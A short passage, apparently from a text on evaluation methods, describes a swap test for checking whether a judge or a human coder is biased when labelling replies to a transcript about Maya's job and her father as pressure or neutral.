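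An assessor can test a judge for this bias by rewriting the transcript with the two sides swapped, so that the replies dwell on Maya's father and pass over her questions about the job. If the judge calls this version pressure but the original neutral, it is biased. Human coders should take the same test, since they also have views about how much a daughter owes her father.
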